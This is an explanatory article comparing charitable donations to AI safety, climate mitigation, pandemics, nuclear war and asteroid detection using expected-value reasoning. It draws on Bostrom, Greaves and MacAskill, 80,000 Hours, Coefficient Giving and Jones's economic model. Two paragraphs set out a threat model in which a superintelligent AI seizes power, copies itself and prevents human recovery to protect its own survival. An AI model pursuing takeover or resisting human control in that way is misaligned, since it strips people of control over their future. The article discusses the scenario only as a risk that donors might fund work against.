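# Comparing donations to AI safety, climate mitigation and other catastrophic risks by expected value

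## How donors compare catastrophic risks by expected value

Expected-value comparison is a method for choosing between charitable causes whose results are uncertain. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Donors use the method when they want to reduce global catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that causes death or damage worldwide. A charity that works against nuclear war can at best lower the probability of one, and nobody can directly observe whether it did. For comparison, a charity that hands out malaria nets can count them and estimate the deaths they prevented.

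AI safety research, one of several options for a donor with this aim, tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Technical researchers study how to train these systems to do what their developers intend, how to notice when they do not, and how to keep control of them when that happens. Policy work concerns the institutions around the systems, such as laws, standards, treaties and the public bodies that test new models. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, made five policy grants of this kind in the first half of 2026, some to help regulators test for the right risks and others to make the testing institutions harder to dismantle.

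Climate mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, whether by paying for cleaner technology or by pressing governments to act. The remaining candidates are preventing or containing pandemics, making nuclear war less likely or less deadly, and addressing food supply collapse, including through research on resilient foods (foods people can produce at scale when sunlight or normal farming fails). Donors need to estimate what a further donation to each cause would achieve. The cause where it would achieve the most can easily be different from the one that addresses the worst disaster.

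### The formula

The usual calculation has three factors:

value per dollar = probability of the catastrophe × size of the loss × fraction of the risk removed per dollar

Dividing the cost of a program by the number of lives it is expected to save gives a cost per life saved. Asteroids are the easiest example, because they are the one large risk whose probabilities scientists can estimate objectively, by tracking objects in space and studying old craters. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, applied this calculation to the search for dangerous asteroids that began in the 1990s, which had cost about $600 million. The chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in a given century is about 1 in 5,000, and such an impact might kill a quarter of humanity, or 1.9 billion people. Newberry assumed that early warning gives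 a 1 in 20 chance of averting the damage. Multiplying the number of deaths by the two probabilities gives 19,000 expected lives saved, at about $31,600 each.

Newberry acknowledged that the 1 in 20 figure was a placeholder, since nobody had ever averted an impact at the time. Using 1 in 100 instead raises the cost to $158,000 a life. So even for the best-measured risk, the estimate of what the money achieves is largely a guess.

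Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used the same structure for biological weapons. They divided the cost by the product of the number of events expected in a century, the life-years lost in each, and the fraction by which the spending would reduce the risk.

### What the next dollar buys

Newberry's $31,600 a life is an average over money that governments have already spent. A donor needs the marginal value, the good done by the next dollar. Astronomers have tracked over 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, which leaves a risk of about 1 in 120,000 for the coming century, or about 16,000 expected deaths. Newberry assumed that tracking the rest would cost $1.2 billion and arrived at $75,000 a life, more than double the average. This is probably too low, because it assumes that finding the remaining asteroids would remove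 nearly all of the risk. Using the 1 in 20 from the earlier calculation instead raises the figure to about $1.5 million a life.

A reduction in risk can be relative, meaning a share of the existing risk, or absolute, meaning the change in the probability itself. The expected number of lives saved depends only on the absolute reduction. AI Impacts, a research group, suggested as a working assumption that planetary defence at $250 million a year would be 50% effective against objects that threaten human extinction. On Newberry's figures, the chance of a 10-kilometre impact is 1 in 1.5 million a century, with perhaps a 1% chance that it would end humanity. The 50% cut therefore lowers the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 300 million a century.

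Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that spending $250 billion on health systems over a century would cut the extinction risk from bioweapons by only 1%. Under their highest risk estimate, a 2% chance of extinction within the century, that cut would lower the absolute risk by 1 in 5,000, which is 60,000 times the asteroid reduction for ten times the money. Under their lowest estimate, it would lower the absolute risk by about 1 in 60 million. Donors therefore need to know the initial risk to judge a charity's claim that it cuts a risk by some percentage.

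### Units and conversions

Researchers report results in several units, and most of the conversions are simple once the assumptions are in the open.

A "life saved" is one expected death prevented. Health economists often prefer the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Converting lives to life-years requires the number of years lost per death. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* starts from a world population of 7.6 billion with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so the sudden death of everyone would take away 32.5 years per person, or 247 billion life-years in total. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a round 50 years per life. A cost of $122 per life is therefore $3.75 per life-year by the first convention and $2.44 by the second, a small gap compared with others in this field.

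Climate charities report their results in tonnes of carbon dioxide. To convert tonnes into lives, a donor needs the mortality cost of carbon, which is the expected number of deaths caused by emitting one more tonne.

The natural unit for extinction risks is a change in probability. A basis point is an absolute change of 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, and a microprobability is an absolute change of 1 in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, one microprobability of everyone dying equals 8,200 expected deaths, and one basis point equals 820,000. Some authors instead quote the reduction per dollar, which produces numbers that are hard to read. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* collects thresholds for funding work on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could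 have been worth. The median threshold is 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, which equals $4.6 million per microprobability, or about $460 million per basis point.

The results can be compared with two figures from Newberry, who put the cost of saving a life through the most effective traditional charities at about $3,500 and the value of a statistical life at about $9 million. The value of a statistical life is what a society will pay to prevent one expected death, inferred from what people pay for small reductions in risk. An intervention that saves a life for $75,000 is therefore good value for a rich government, but a donor could save more lives with the same money by buying malaria nets.

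### Two invented projects

In this invented example, two projects each cost a donor $1 million, and the numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. Project A funds AI safety research that lowers by 1 in a million the chance that all 8.2 billion people die. Project B funds climate work that avoids 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the assumed mortality cost of carbon is one death per 4,400 tonnes.

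| | Effect of $1 million | Expected lives saved, people alive now | Cost per life | Cost per life if 10¹⁴ future people also count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 1 in 1 million less chance of extinction | 8,200 | $122 | 1 cent |
| Project A, weaker effect | 1 in 100 million less chance of extinction | 82 | $12,200 | $1 |
| Project B | 1 million tonnes of CO₂ avoided | 227 | $4,400 | $4,400 |

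If the research does what its supporters hope, A's expected value is 36 times B's, but if the effect is a hundred times smaller, B's is nearly three times A's. The two projects break even when A lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 36 million, and no experiment could show a donor whether a given research grant does more or less than that. B's numbers are uncertain too, but a donor can partly check them because tonnes of emissions can be measured and there is a body of research on how heat affects people.

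The last column of the table adds future generations. Newberry estimated that about 10¹⁴ people will live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so even the weaker version of Project A now saves a million expected lives, at a dollar each. The estimate for Project B doesn't change unless the donor thinks that emissions also affect the odds of human survival. Project A now has the higher expected value if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 440 billion, a threshold too low to be a practical constraint.

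Spending on the asteroid search also shows how the size of the loss can outweigh the other two factors. Newberry repeated the calculation for asteroids of 10 kilometres or more, which are some 300 times less likely to strike but might kill everyone. Assuming people stay on Earth, the search cost about $18,000 per life saved. If they spread through the Solar System, which Newberry took to mean 10²⁷ lives, the same search saved around 500 million lives per dollar. He treated both results as tentative upper bounds, since scientists do not agree that even a very large impact would cause extinction. Once a donor accepts numbers like these, disputes over whether a programme works 5% or 1% of the time hardly affect the ranking.

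### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Project A's microprobability has to come from somewhere, and most donors cannot estimate it directly. A common approach is to break the problem into parts. Holden Karnofsky developed an informal version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. The careers charity 80,000 Hours later published a quantitative version, which Owen Cotton-Barratt had worked out in 2014:

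- scale = good done per 1% of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources per extra dollar

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. The framework therefore rearranges the earlier formula. Scale includes the probability and size of the loss, while tractability and neglectedness together give the fraction of the risk removed per dollar.

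Project A fits as follows, again with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century that a catastrophe kills everyone. That is 82 million expected deaths, so solving 1% of the problem saves 820,000 lives. If the field already spends $100 million, another $1 million enlarges it by 1%. If a 1% enlargement solves 0.01% of the problem, that $1 million saves 8,200 lives, as in the table. If the field instead spends $10 billion, the same $1 million enlarges it by only 0.01% and saves 82 lives. The hundredfold gap between the hopeful and the weaker version of Project A could thus come entirely from how much the field already spends.

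This is why donors put so much weight on neglectedness, meaning how little money and labour a problem already receives compared with its size. That emphasis assumes that a 1% increase in resources is worth about as much in a large field as in a small one. Cotton-Barratt suggested thinking of a cause as a problem of unknown difficulty, and for such problems the assumption is at least reasonable. If nobody knows whether the solution will take a million dollars or ten billion, each proportional increase has a roughly similar chance of being the one that solves the problem. The assumption is weaker where existing funders know what they are doing. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* points out that when other donors share one's values, are well informed and behave fairly rationally, they may have looked at a neglected cause and had reason to pass over it.

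### Early cost-benefit work

Before donors used this method, Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would not pose a real threat without decades of scientific advance. Part of his case was to average losses over time. Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, an average of 2,500 deaths a year. Posner (2006) argues in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* that the annual cost of protection must be compared with the annual expected loss, not the total.

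His book also described a test he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided the annual spending on the asteroid threat, about $4 million, by the loss from an extinction-level strike, which he put at $600 trillion. That figure counts 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future people, at $50,000 a life. The result, roughly 1 in 100 million, is the yearly probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If the true probability is much higher, society is spending too little. For a two-kilometre asteroid, the spending implied a yearly probability of 1 in 800 million, while astronomers estimated about 1 in 250,000.

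In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) objected that Posner's test compares total effects when it should compare marginal ones. Let E be annual spending, L the loss and P(E) a probability that falls as spending rises. Society does best by minimising E + P(E) × L, which means spending until the last dollar reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar. If P(E) = k × E⁻ᵃ, the best ratio of E to L is a × P, whereas Posner's test gives P, so the two agree only when a equals 1. If no available measure lowers the probability, the right amount to spend is zero, however large the loss. Parson tolerated the test for rough comparisons between numbers far apart, and he found the case for more spending on asteroids persuasive.

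Posner had allowed for future people by doubling the death toll. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, counted the value of all future human lives, and so could defend spending on very unlikely events. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report his result for asteroid defence as about $2.50 per life-year. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, trace the same argument from asteroids to climate change in 2016 and pandemics in 2017. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* argues, without relying on the far future, that standard cost-benefit analysis implies much more government spending on catastrophic risk.

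### Public evaluations of AI safety charities

The donors who adopted the method most eagerly belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to find where money does the most good. In global health, they can rely on GiveWell, which publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for individual charities. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a post on the movement's online forum, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone published similar estimates for AI safety, such as how much $10 million would reduce extinction risk, and the answer was no.

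Most of the people who replied worked in or near grantmaking, and their reasons were practical. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, thought rough estimates were possible but said that readers would disagree widely about the inputs and that different inputs would radically change the results. He still wanted more people to try. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy noted that research directions can go out of fashion within a few years, whereas GiveWell relies on studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. Longview Philanthropy uses private estimates to advise donors who give more than $100,000 a year. Austin Chen of Manifund, a funding platform, expected to publish some rudimentary results. When asked again in April 2026, he pointed to an analysis of AI safety YouTubers and had nothing else in preparation.

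Two projects from 2026 come closer to what Trazzi asked for, but neither supplies it. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announces a public database of organisations and researchers seeking money, led by the software founder Matt Brooks. Experienced reviewers publish their top picks there and explain them. Donors could use it to see who needs funds and whom the reviewers trust, but it isn't meant to estimate lives saved per dollar. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes a trial of FutureSearch, a commercial AI forecasting tool, by an employee of the company. The tool forecast the prospects of 18 AI safety proposals, open at the end of July 2026, with and without a grant. The difference between the two forecasts is meant to estimate the grant's marginal effect. For one journalism project, meeting the full request of $171,000 raised the forecast chance of success from 78% to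 81%. Success meant a citation in two official government proceedings, which is still several steps away from changing the probability of a catastrophe.

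## The case for AI safety first, based on the long-term future

Some donors put AI safety ahead of every other cause because they think an AI catastrophe could cost humanity its entire future. Their argument is a form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in choosing what to do now. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A future person's life counts for as much as a present person's.
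2. Far more people could live in the future than are alive today.
3. Extinction, or some equally permanent disaster, would take all of that away.
4. Advanced AI is the likeliest cause of such a loss this century.
5. AI safety receives little money for the size of the problem.
6. So a further dollar does the most good there.

AI does not come into it until the fourth premise. Someone who accepts the first three could still give to asteroid detection or biosecurity.

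### What extinction would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for preventing extinction. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) uses a thought experiment from Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second ends civilisation for good, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

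Bostrom turned this into a number. He took the billion years from Parfit and assumed that the planet could sustain at least a billion people at a time. With lives of about a century, that gives:

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

To keep the case simple, he also assumed that the value of a life does not depend on when someone lives it or whether that person exists yet. Lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million, lives. He chose this reduction as an illustration and did not estimate what it would cost.

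A second calculation uses 10⁵² lives, a figure from his earlier work that assumes future minds will run mostly on computers across the reachable universe. If that figure has a 1% chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁵⁰. Cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, should then be worth 10³⁰ lives. The paper gives a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is ten billion times too small. A reader asked about the sum in an online post, *help me understand this expected value calculation*. This error would ruin most cost-effectiveness estimates, but it doesn't change the conclusion here, because either number far exceeds the good a donor could do for people alive today.

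Bostrom derived a rule of thumb from these sums, which he called maxipok. It says to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He listed machine intelligence alongside biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology as possible sources of large risks, without singling out AI. He suggested that the best use of money at the time might be research on these risks.

### How many people the future might hold

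A donor may not want to base a decision on minds in distant galaxies, so Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, tried to show that much smaller future populations support the same conclusion. They took three settings from Newberry, each with and without digital minds. The figures are total future lives.

| Where people live | Biological people only | With digital minds |
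|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

The smallest figure assumes 10 billion people a century for a million years, which is within the usual lifespan of a mammal species. The expected number depends almost entirely on the largest scenario a donor considers possible. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, whereas a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the total.

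Greaves and MacAskill thought that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings would be at least 10²⁴, and used this as their main estimate. A 1 in 1,000 chance of settling the Solar System is enough to support it. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, requires a 1 in a billion chance of settlement. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and never creates digital minds. Newberry supplied the durations and populations, but the probabilities are Greaves and MacAskill's own judgement.

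The size of the future supports the argument only if something a donor does today still matters in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of most choices fade. The exceptions involve "persistent states", which are conditions the world tends to stay in for a very long time. Extinction and the continued existence of humanity are both persistent states, so a donation that shifts the odds between them has an effect that lasts as long as the resulting state does.

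They think rule by a superintelligent AI could be another, because the AI could copy itself indefinitely and watch for any challenge. An AI might seize power to pursue its own goals, or an authoritarian leader might use AI to dominate the world and then hand control to a system with his values built in. Many beings could still exist in either case, since a ruler with almost any ambition would want a large workforce. But humanity would lose control over how well those beings live. The estimate for AI safety counts only outcomes at least as bad as extinction.

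### The cost-effectiveness estimate for AI safety

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for estimates of what AI safety work achieves. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1%, deliberately below the 1–10% they found in expert judgement, which included a survey of 352 AI researchers with a median of 5%. They estimated, without citing a source, that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove 1% of that risk. Multiplying the two figures gives an absolute reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or 10 microprobabilities.

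An earlier draft, which a critic quotes in *against longtermism*, assumed that $1 billion could achieve a reduction of 0.001%. The 2021 version derives the same figure from the two inputs. This is an improvement because readers can check the first input against surveys, but the second is still an assumption.

The paper gives similar estimates for pandemics and asteroids, and compares all three with bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. Each entry is the expected number of lives saved or added per $100.

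| What $100 pays for | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, near-term effect only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The AI estimate is the same per dollar as the estimate for the weaker version of the hypothetical Project A. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, it could therefore be 4,000 times too high and AI safety would still match bednets. On these numbers, the case depends on counting future generations, because if only people alive today count, saving a life through AI safety costs three times as much as saving one with bednets.

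In the right-hand column, AI safety is the only long-term option that beats bednets. A donor who doubts that people will ever settle space or create digital minds is therefore left relying on the AI safety estimate, which has the least evidence behind it.

Greaves and MacAskill wanted to show that at least one available option does far more for the distant future than bednets do for the present. They did not try to choose between AI and pandemics, and they allow that the best option might be to fund further research or to invest the money and give later. To justify giving to AI safety now, a donor also has to think that waiting would be worse, and the usual reason is that advanced AI may arrive soon.

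### Why climate mitigation comes lower

People who hold this view expect humanity to survive and recover in nearly all climate scenarios, including very bad ones. Bostrom classifies a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if civilisation never recovers from it, no matter how many people die.

The expected loss from a catastrophe depends heavily on whether humanity recovers, as a hypothetical comparison shows. Suppose climate change were certain to kill a billion people, and the survivors then rebuilt everything. If 10¹⁴ future lives were at stake, a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction would carry the same expected loss. If 10²⁴ were at stake, a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance would carry the same expected loss.

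Climate mitigation also receives far more money. 80,000 Hours estimates that preventing engineered pandemics gets $1–2 billion a year, about a five-hundredth of what climate change gets. By the neglectedness argument, an extra dollar for climate therefore tends to achieve less. Greaves and MacAskill also think climate change and nuclear waste are the only two subjects on which people already consider effects centuries ahead.

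This argument does not depend on climate harm being small. 80,000 Hours expects warming to cause "many millions of avoidable deaths" and says that climate change needs more resources than it has. Donors can accept far worse forecasts and still give to AI safety, so long as they expect humanity to recover.

The ranking is sensitive to that expectation. If warming made an unrecovered collapse even slightly more likely, for example by raising the chance of war between nuclear powers, the same arithmetic would make that added risk the largest part of the harm from warming. A longtermist who wants to dismiss climate mitigation needs a reason to think that each dollar spent on it reduces this risk very little, and the size of the direct death toll is not such a reason.

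### Why AI comes above pandemics and nuclear war

Pandemics and nuclear war are harder to set aside, because either could plausibly kill most of humanity. The first argument for ranking AI higher is again about survivors. A virus does not target isolated survivors, and a nuclear war ends when the weapons are gone. In the takeover scenario that Greaves and MacAskill describe, the AI system has a reason to prevent human recovery, because it would threaten the system's survival. A larger share of AI catastrophes would therefore be permanent than of pandemics or nuclear wars.

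Their numbers seem to support the ranking too, since AI safety does roughly 5,000 times as much per dollar as pandemic prevention. Most of that gap comes from the choice of programme. For pandemics, they used a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over the century and assumed, following Millett and Snyder-Beattie, that $250 billion would remove 1% of that risk. The higher AI risk accounts for a factor of 22, and the lower cost of removing 1% of it accounts for a factor of 250. But the $250 billion is a high-end cost for improving health systems in general, while the $1 billion is for ideal AI safety projects that nobody has costed. If equally well-aimed biosecurity work could also remove 1% of its risk for $1 billion, AI safety would do only 22 times as much per dollar. They also left out a 2% estimate of pandemic risk because it came from a method they considered flawed. With that estimate and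 the same $1 billion cost, pandemic prevention would do 20 times as much per dollar as AI safety.

The other main argument is that safe AI would protect against the other catastrophic risks, whereas a better vaccine, for example, would not make an AI system safe. A well-aligned superintelligent system, one that reliably does what people intend, could design vaccines, detect new pathogens, make clean energy cheaper and help governments verify arms treaties. 80,000 Hours makes the broader claim that AI might affect every other problem on its list.

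How much this is worth depends on timing. In this invented example, humanity faces a 4% chance of extinction from pandemics and war before advanced AI arrives, then a 10% chance from AI itself. After that, pandemics and war pose another 4% risk, which well-aligned AI would cut to 1%. With that cut, the chance of surviving all three periods is 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.99, or 85.5%.

- Cutting the AI risk from 10% to 9% raises that chance by 0.95 percentage points.
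- Cutting the earlier risk from 4% to 3% raises it by 0.89 points.
- Removing a quarter of the later risk raises it by 0.22 points, because AI would have dealt with most of that risk anyway.

The protective argument is a good reason to discount work on dangers that would come after advanced AI, but not to neglect a pandemic that could happen next year. It weakens the case for climate mitigation more than the case for biosecurity, because much of the benefit of cutting emissions today arrives decades later. The discount is smaller if advanced AI takes a long time to arrive.

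Donors who help ease great power rivalry may make AI safer, so the claim that help flows only one way is also too strong for war. 80,000 Hours warns that this rivalry speeds up dangerous arms races, and Greaves and MacAskill count international cooperation as part of reducing AI risk. An AI system that merely obeys its owner would not protect people if the owner wanted a new weapon or a coup. The protective argument therefore supports policy work on who controls AI as much as technical work on alignment.

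### How 80,000 Hours ranks the causes

80,000 Hours began by recommending global health. *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, by its co-founder Todd, describes how it moved on to pandemics and AI. 80,000 Hours' list of problems is for people choosing careers, but many of the considerations also apply to donations.

In early 2026, 80,000 Hours ranked AI takeover as the most pressing problem, followed by the use of AI to seize power and then by catastrophic pandemics. Newer concerns came next, mostly about AI, such as the moral status of digital minds. Below these were great power war, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and, last, climate change. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the charity merged its separate entry for nuclear weapons into great power conflict, in the same revision that added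 AI-enabled power grabs near the top. It adds that even the problems near the bottom are far more pressing than what most people work on.

80,000 Hours' reasons for putting AI first closely follow the longtermist argument. It argues that the consequences could be as severe as extinction, that AI is progressing too fast to wait for certainty, and that, by its count, fewer than 10,000 people worldwide are working to reduce the risks. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives a figure of about 1,000 people for alignment and control alone.

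80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that the order of its list is wrong in some ways. It stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to transformative AI after changing strategy in April 2025, so climate's place at the bottom comes mainly from older research. If readers reject its views on AI, existential risk, future generations, uncertain projects and animals, it suggests global health as the likely top problem. If they set aside only future generations and animals, but still expect transformative AI by 2030, it thinks AI and pandemics would plausibly stay on top.

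### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, runs separate funds for different causes and does not publish a ranking of them. Its budget strongly favors AI among the catastrophic risks, but it funds others too. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

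Global health receives sums of the same order as AI. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. That is more than twice the $418 million in total grants that GiveWell reports for 2025 in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The largest grant that Coefficient Giving had announced was $276 million, shared with GiveWell, for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

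Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that the organisation divides its money by trying to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them, moving money towards a fund until its next dollar does no more good than a dollar elsewhere. Some of its budget decisions are between worldviews, and a single expected-value calculation would not settle those. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, spent most of his time there on global health and wellbeing and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He writes that people who expected rapid AI progress have since predicted events better than he did. Outside donors also affect the split because they can choose which funds to support, and *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* acknowledges that the result may differ from what the organisation would consider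 ideal.

80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving among the sources of its research and advice, so the two organisations' support for the argument is not independent.

Coefficient Giving's growth also weakens the premise that AI safety is neglected. Greaves and MacAskill called neglectedness crucial to their argument and noted that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then the only major foundation focused on AI risk, spent under $30 million a year on it. Coefficient Giving now expects to commit roughly $1 billion, the amount in their estimate, in a single year. If each proportional increase in funding does equal good, a 33-fold increase means the next dollar does a thirty-third as much good. On their restricted estimate, that dollar would still do about 120 times as much good as a dollar spent on bednets. AI safety's lead over biosecurity is less secure, because Coefficient Giving's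 biosecurity budget is still several times smaller than its AI budget.

More money may follow. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged 80% of their wealth, which would be about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, notes that the money is not guaranteed. Coefficient Giving argues that the prospect is a reason to give sooner, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well.

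## The case for preventing AI catastrophe based on people alive today

A donor who gives no weight to future generations can still conclude that AI safety deserves far more money. An AI catastrophe that ended humanity would kill everyone alive today, and governments already spend heavily to protect their citizens from much smaller risks. On a present-lives valuation, which counts only people alive now or in the next few decades, extinction would end about 8.2 billion lives. Longtermists count far more lives, so this argument depends more than theirs on how likely the catastrophe is and how much donations reduce that risk.

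The fullest versions of it ask how much a whole country should spend, not what a donor's next dollar would achieve.

### What a 1% risk is worth

The argument starts from the value of a statistical life. US agencies mostly infer it from how much more employers pay people to do dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

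In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) applied that $10 million to AI. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, avoiding that risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than a year's US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The amount can reasonably exceed one year's income because it would protect the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Spread over the two decades in which the risk might arrive, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

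Removing the whole risk would be worth about 5% of GDP a year, so a programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth about 0.5%. This is why Jones says that the right amount to spend depends on how effective the spending is.

Applying the value of a statistical life to a risk this large is also questionable. Economists estimate it from people's choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000, and someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid one of those may not have $100,000 to avoid a risk a hundred times larger. Jones's full model accounts for this by assuming that each further dollar people give up reduces their well-being more as their consumption falls.

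Jones took the idea for the paper from Covid-19. The pandemic killed roughly 0.3% of Americans, and people limited their economic activity enough to reduce GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. Jones admits the comparison is limited because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44%.

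Covid-19 showed that people will accept large losses to avoid a risk of this size, but those who stayed at home lowered their own risk immediately. An AI safety donor bears the whole cost of the donation and receives a tiny share of the benefit, and nobody can observe whether the donation reduced the risk.

### Jones's model

The model describes a typical person with income y, who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the main case. A planner chooses x to maximise

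u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c = y − x

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, and V is the value of the rest of the person's life. The factor β discounts that value by 1% a year because it comes later. V covers only people alive today. At the best level of spending, the last dollar of consumption given up costs exactly as much as the extra chance of survival is worth. Jones rearranges this condition into a rule of thumb, where s is the share of income that goes to safety:

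s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of consumption for an average American. With a 1% risk and an elasticity of only 0.01, the rule gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

For a fuller answer, he needs a curve that describes how the risk falls as spending rises:

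δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

The risk is δ₀ if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α sets how quickly. Each dollar removes less risk than the one before. Nobody has measured φ or α, so Jones tried wide ranges of values. In his main case, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The last column shows how this changes when he varies one input at a time.

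| Input | Main case | Range | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% | 8.3 if 0.5%; 23.2 if 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% | 5.9 if 20%; 20.8 if 80% |
| Part of that share removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% | 7.2 if 20%; 12.5 if 80% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million | 8.3 if $5 million; 20.2 if $15 million |
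| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 | 16.9 if 5; 10.2 if 20 |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing each input at random from its range, with every value equally likely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, so the best choice was nearly always to spend either a great deal or nothing. Spending nothing was best when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. When Jones added one future generation the size of today's population, the share of runs in which the best level was at least 1% rose to 84.2%. When he instead let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the share rose to 86.5%.

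These shares depend on the ranges, and the range for effectiveness assumes that spending a year's GDP would, on average, remove about half of the removable risk. The shares are therefore not probabilities that a country should spend the money.

### How the model counts the cost

The main result is hard to reconcile with the paper's own inputs. In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones says that in the main case, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, while a year's GDP is $85,000 a person. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP, to lower the risk by a third of a percentage point.

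The likely explanation is that the equations include ten years of spending in the calculation of how far the risk falls, but only one year of it as a cost. If all ten years count as a cost, the first dollar in the main case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best level of spending is zero.

A higher risk or more effective spending would restore the case for spending. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with his other inputs unchanged, the first dollar buys about $2 worth of safety. So the argument based on people alive today can still succeed, but it depends much more on the risk and the effectiveness of the money than the simulations suggest. The figures come from version 0.5 of Jones's paper, a draft from March 2025.

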